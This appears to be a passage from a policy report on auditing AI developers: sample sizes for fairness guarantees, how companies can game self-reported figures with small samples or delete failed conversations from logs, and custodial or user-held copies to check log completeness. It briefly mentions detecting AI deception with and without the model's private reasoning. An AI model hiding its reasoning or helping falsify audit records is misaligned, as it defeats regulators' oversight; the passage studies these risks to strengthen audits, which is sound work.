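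The auditor needs 312 cases from the group itself to make a guarantee about it with the same limit and 2.5% error level. That number gives a group with an acceptable 2% failure rate an 80% chance of passing. If the auditor samples from all requests, the sample has to grow in inverse proportion to the group's share of them. It takes 312/0.01 = 31,200 requests for a group that makes up 1% of the total and 6,240 for one that makes up 5%.

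If the log shows who belongs to the group, the auditor can avoid most of this work by drawing the 312 cases directly from the group's requests. This is easy for language but much harder for ethnicity or disability, which companies often do not record and which an auditor cannot reliably infer from a conversation. The regulator also has to name the groups before the audit, or either side could pick the groups that suit it once the results are in.

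Companies that report their own figures can exploit small samples too. In Burnat and Davidson's six-year simulation, the auditor tolerates a gap of about 3.1 percentage points for a report based on 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for one based on 100, to allow for chance. A company that makes its figure look five points better is therefore caught if it reports on 1,000 cases but not if it reports on 100, even if the auditor checks every report. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the company at the first check. This minimum would also flag an honest company with few users, so the regulator could let small companies combine several periods.

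### What stays with the developer

In all these designs, the developer at first judges the outcomes, keeps the logs and receives the traffic. Judging is the easiest for a regulator to take over, because it can appoint the judges and run its own AI graders instead of the company's. Skilled judges are expensive, as 200 medical conversations may need several days of a doctor's time. Some kinds of deception are also hard to detect without the model's private reasoning, although the replay experiment on public conversations suggests that the loss of accuracy may be modest. For those kinds of deception, the average error was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

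The regulator can only partly move the logs out of the developer's control, but air monitoring shows why it should try. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for signs that their operators had shut them down strategically, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A developer could deposit daily codes or full copies of its logs with a custodian. Companies that carry the traffic, such as cloud providers and app stores, could keep a second record, and deVadoss would make them responsible for enforcement. However, several cloud providers also build AI models, and the proposal doesn't say who would supervise them. Deployers can keep records too. For example, a hospital that sends questions to a developer's model can keep its own copy of each question and answer.

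Customers' traffic cannot be moved away from the developer or deployer, which decides which version of the model and which filters will handle each request. Even outsiders whom the developer invites may be unable to query the model. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not query the main model involved.

A regulator can still test whether the developer's log is complete. It could ask 100 ordinary users to each keep a copy of one conversation, without telling the developer who they are, and then look for those conversations in the log. If the developer of the assistant with the 8% failure rate had deleted every failed conversation, the chance of finding all 100 in the log would be about 0.02%.
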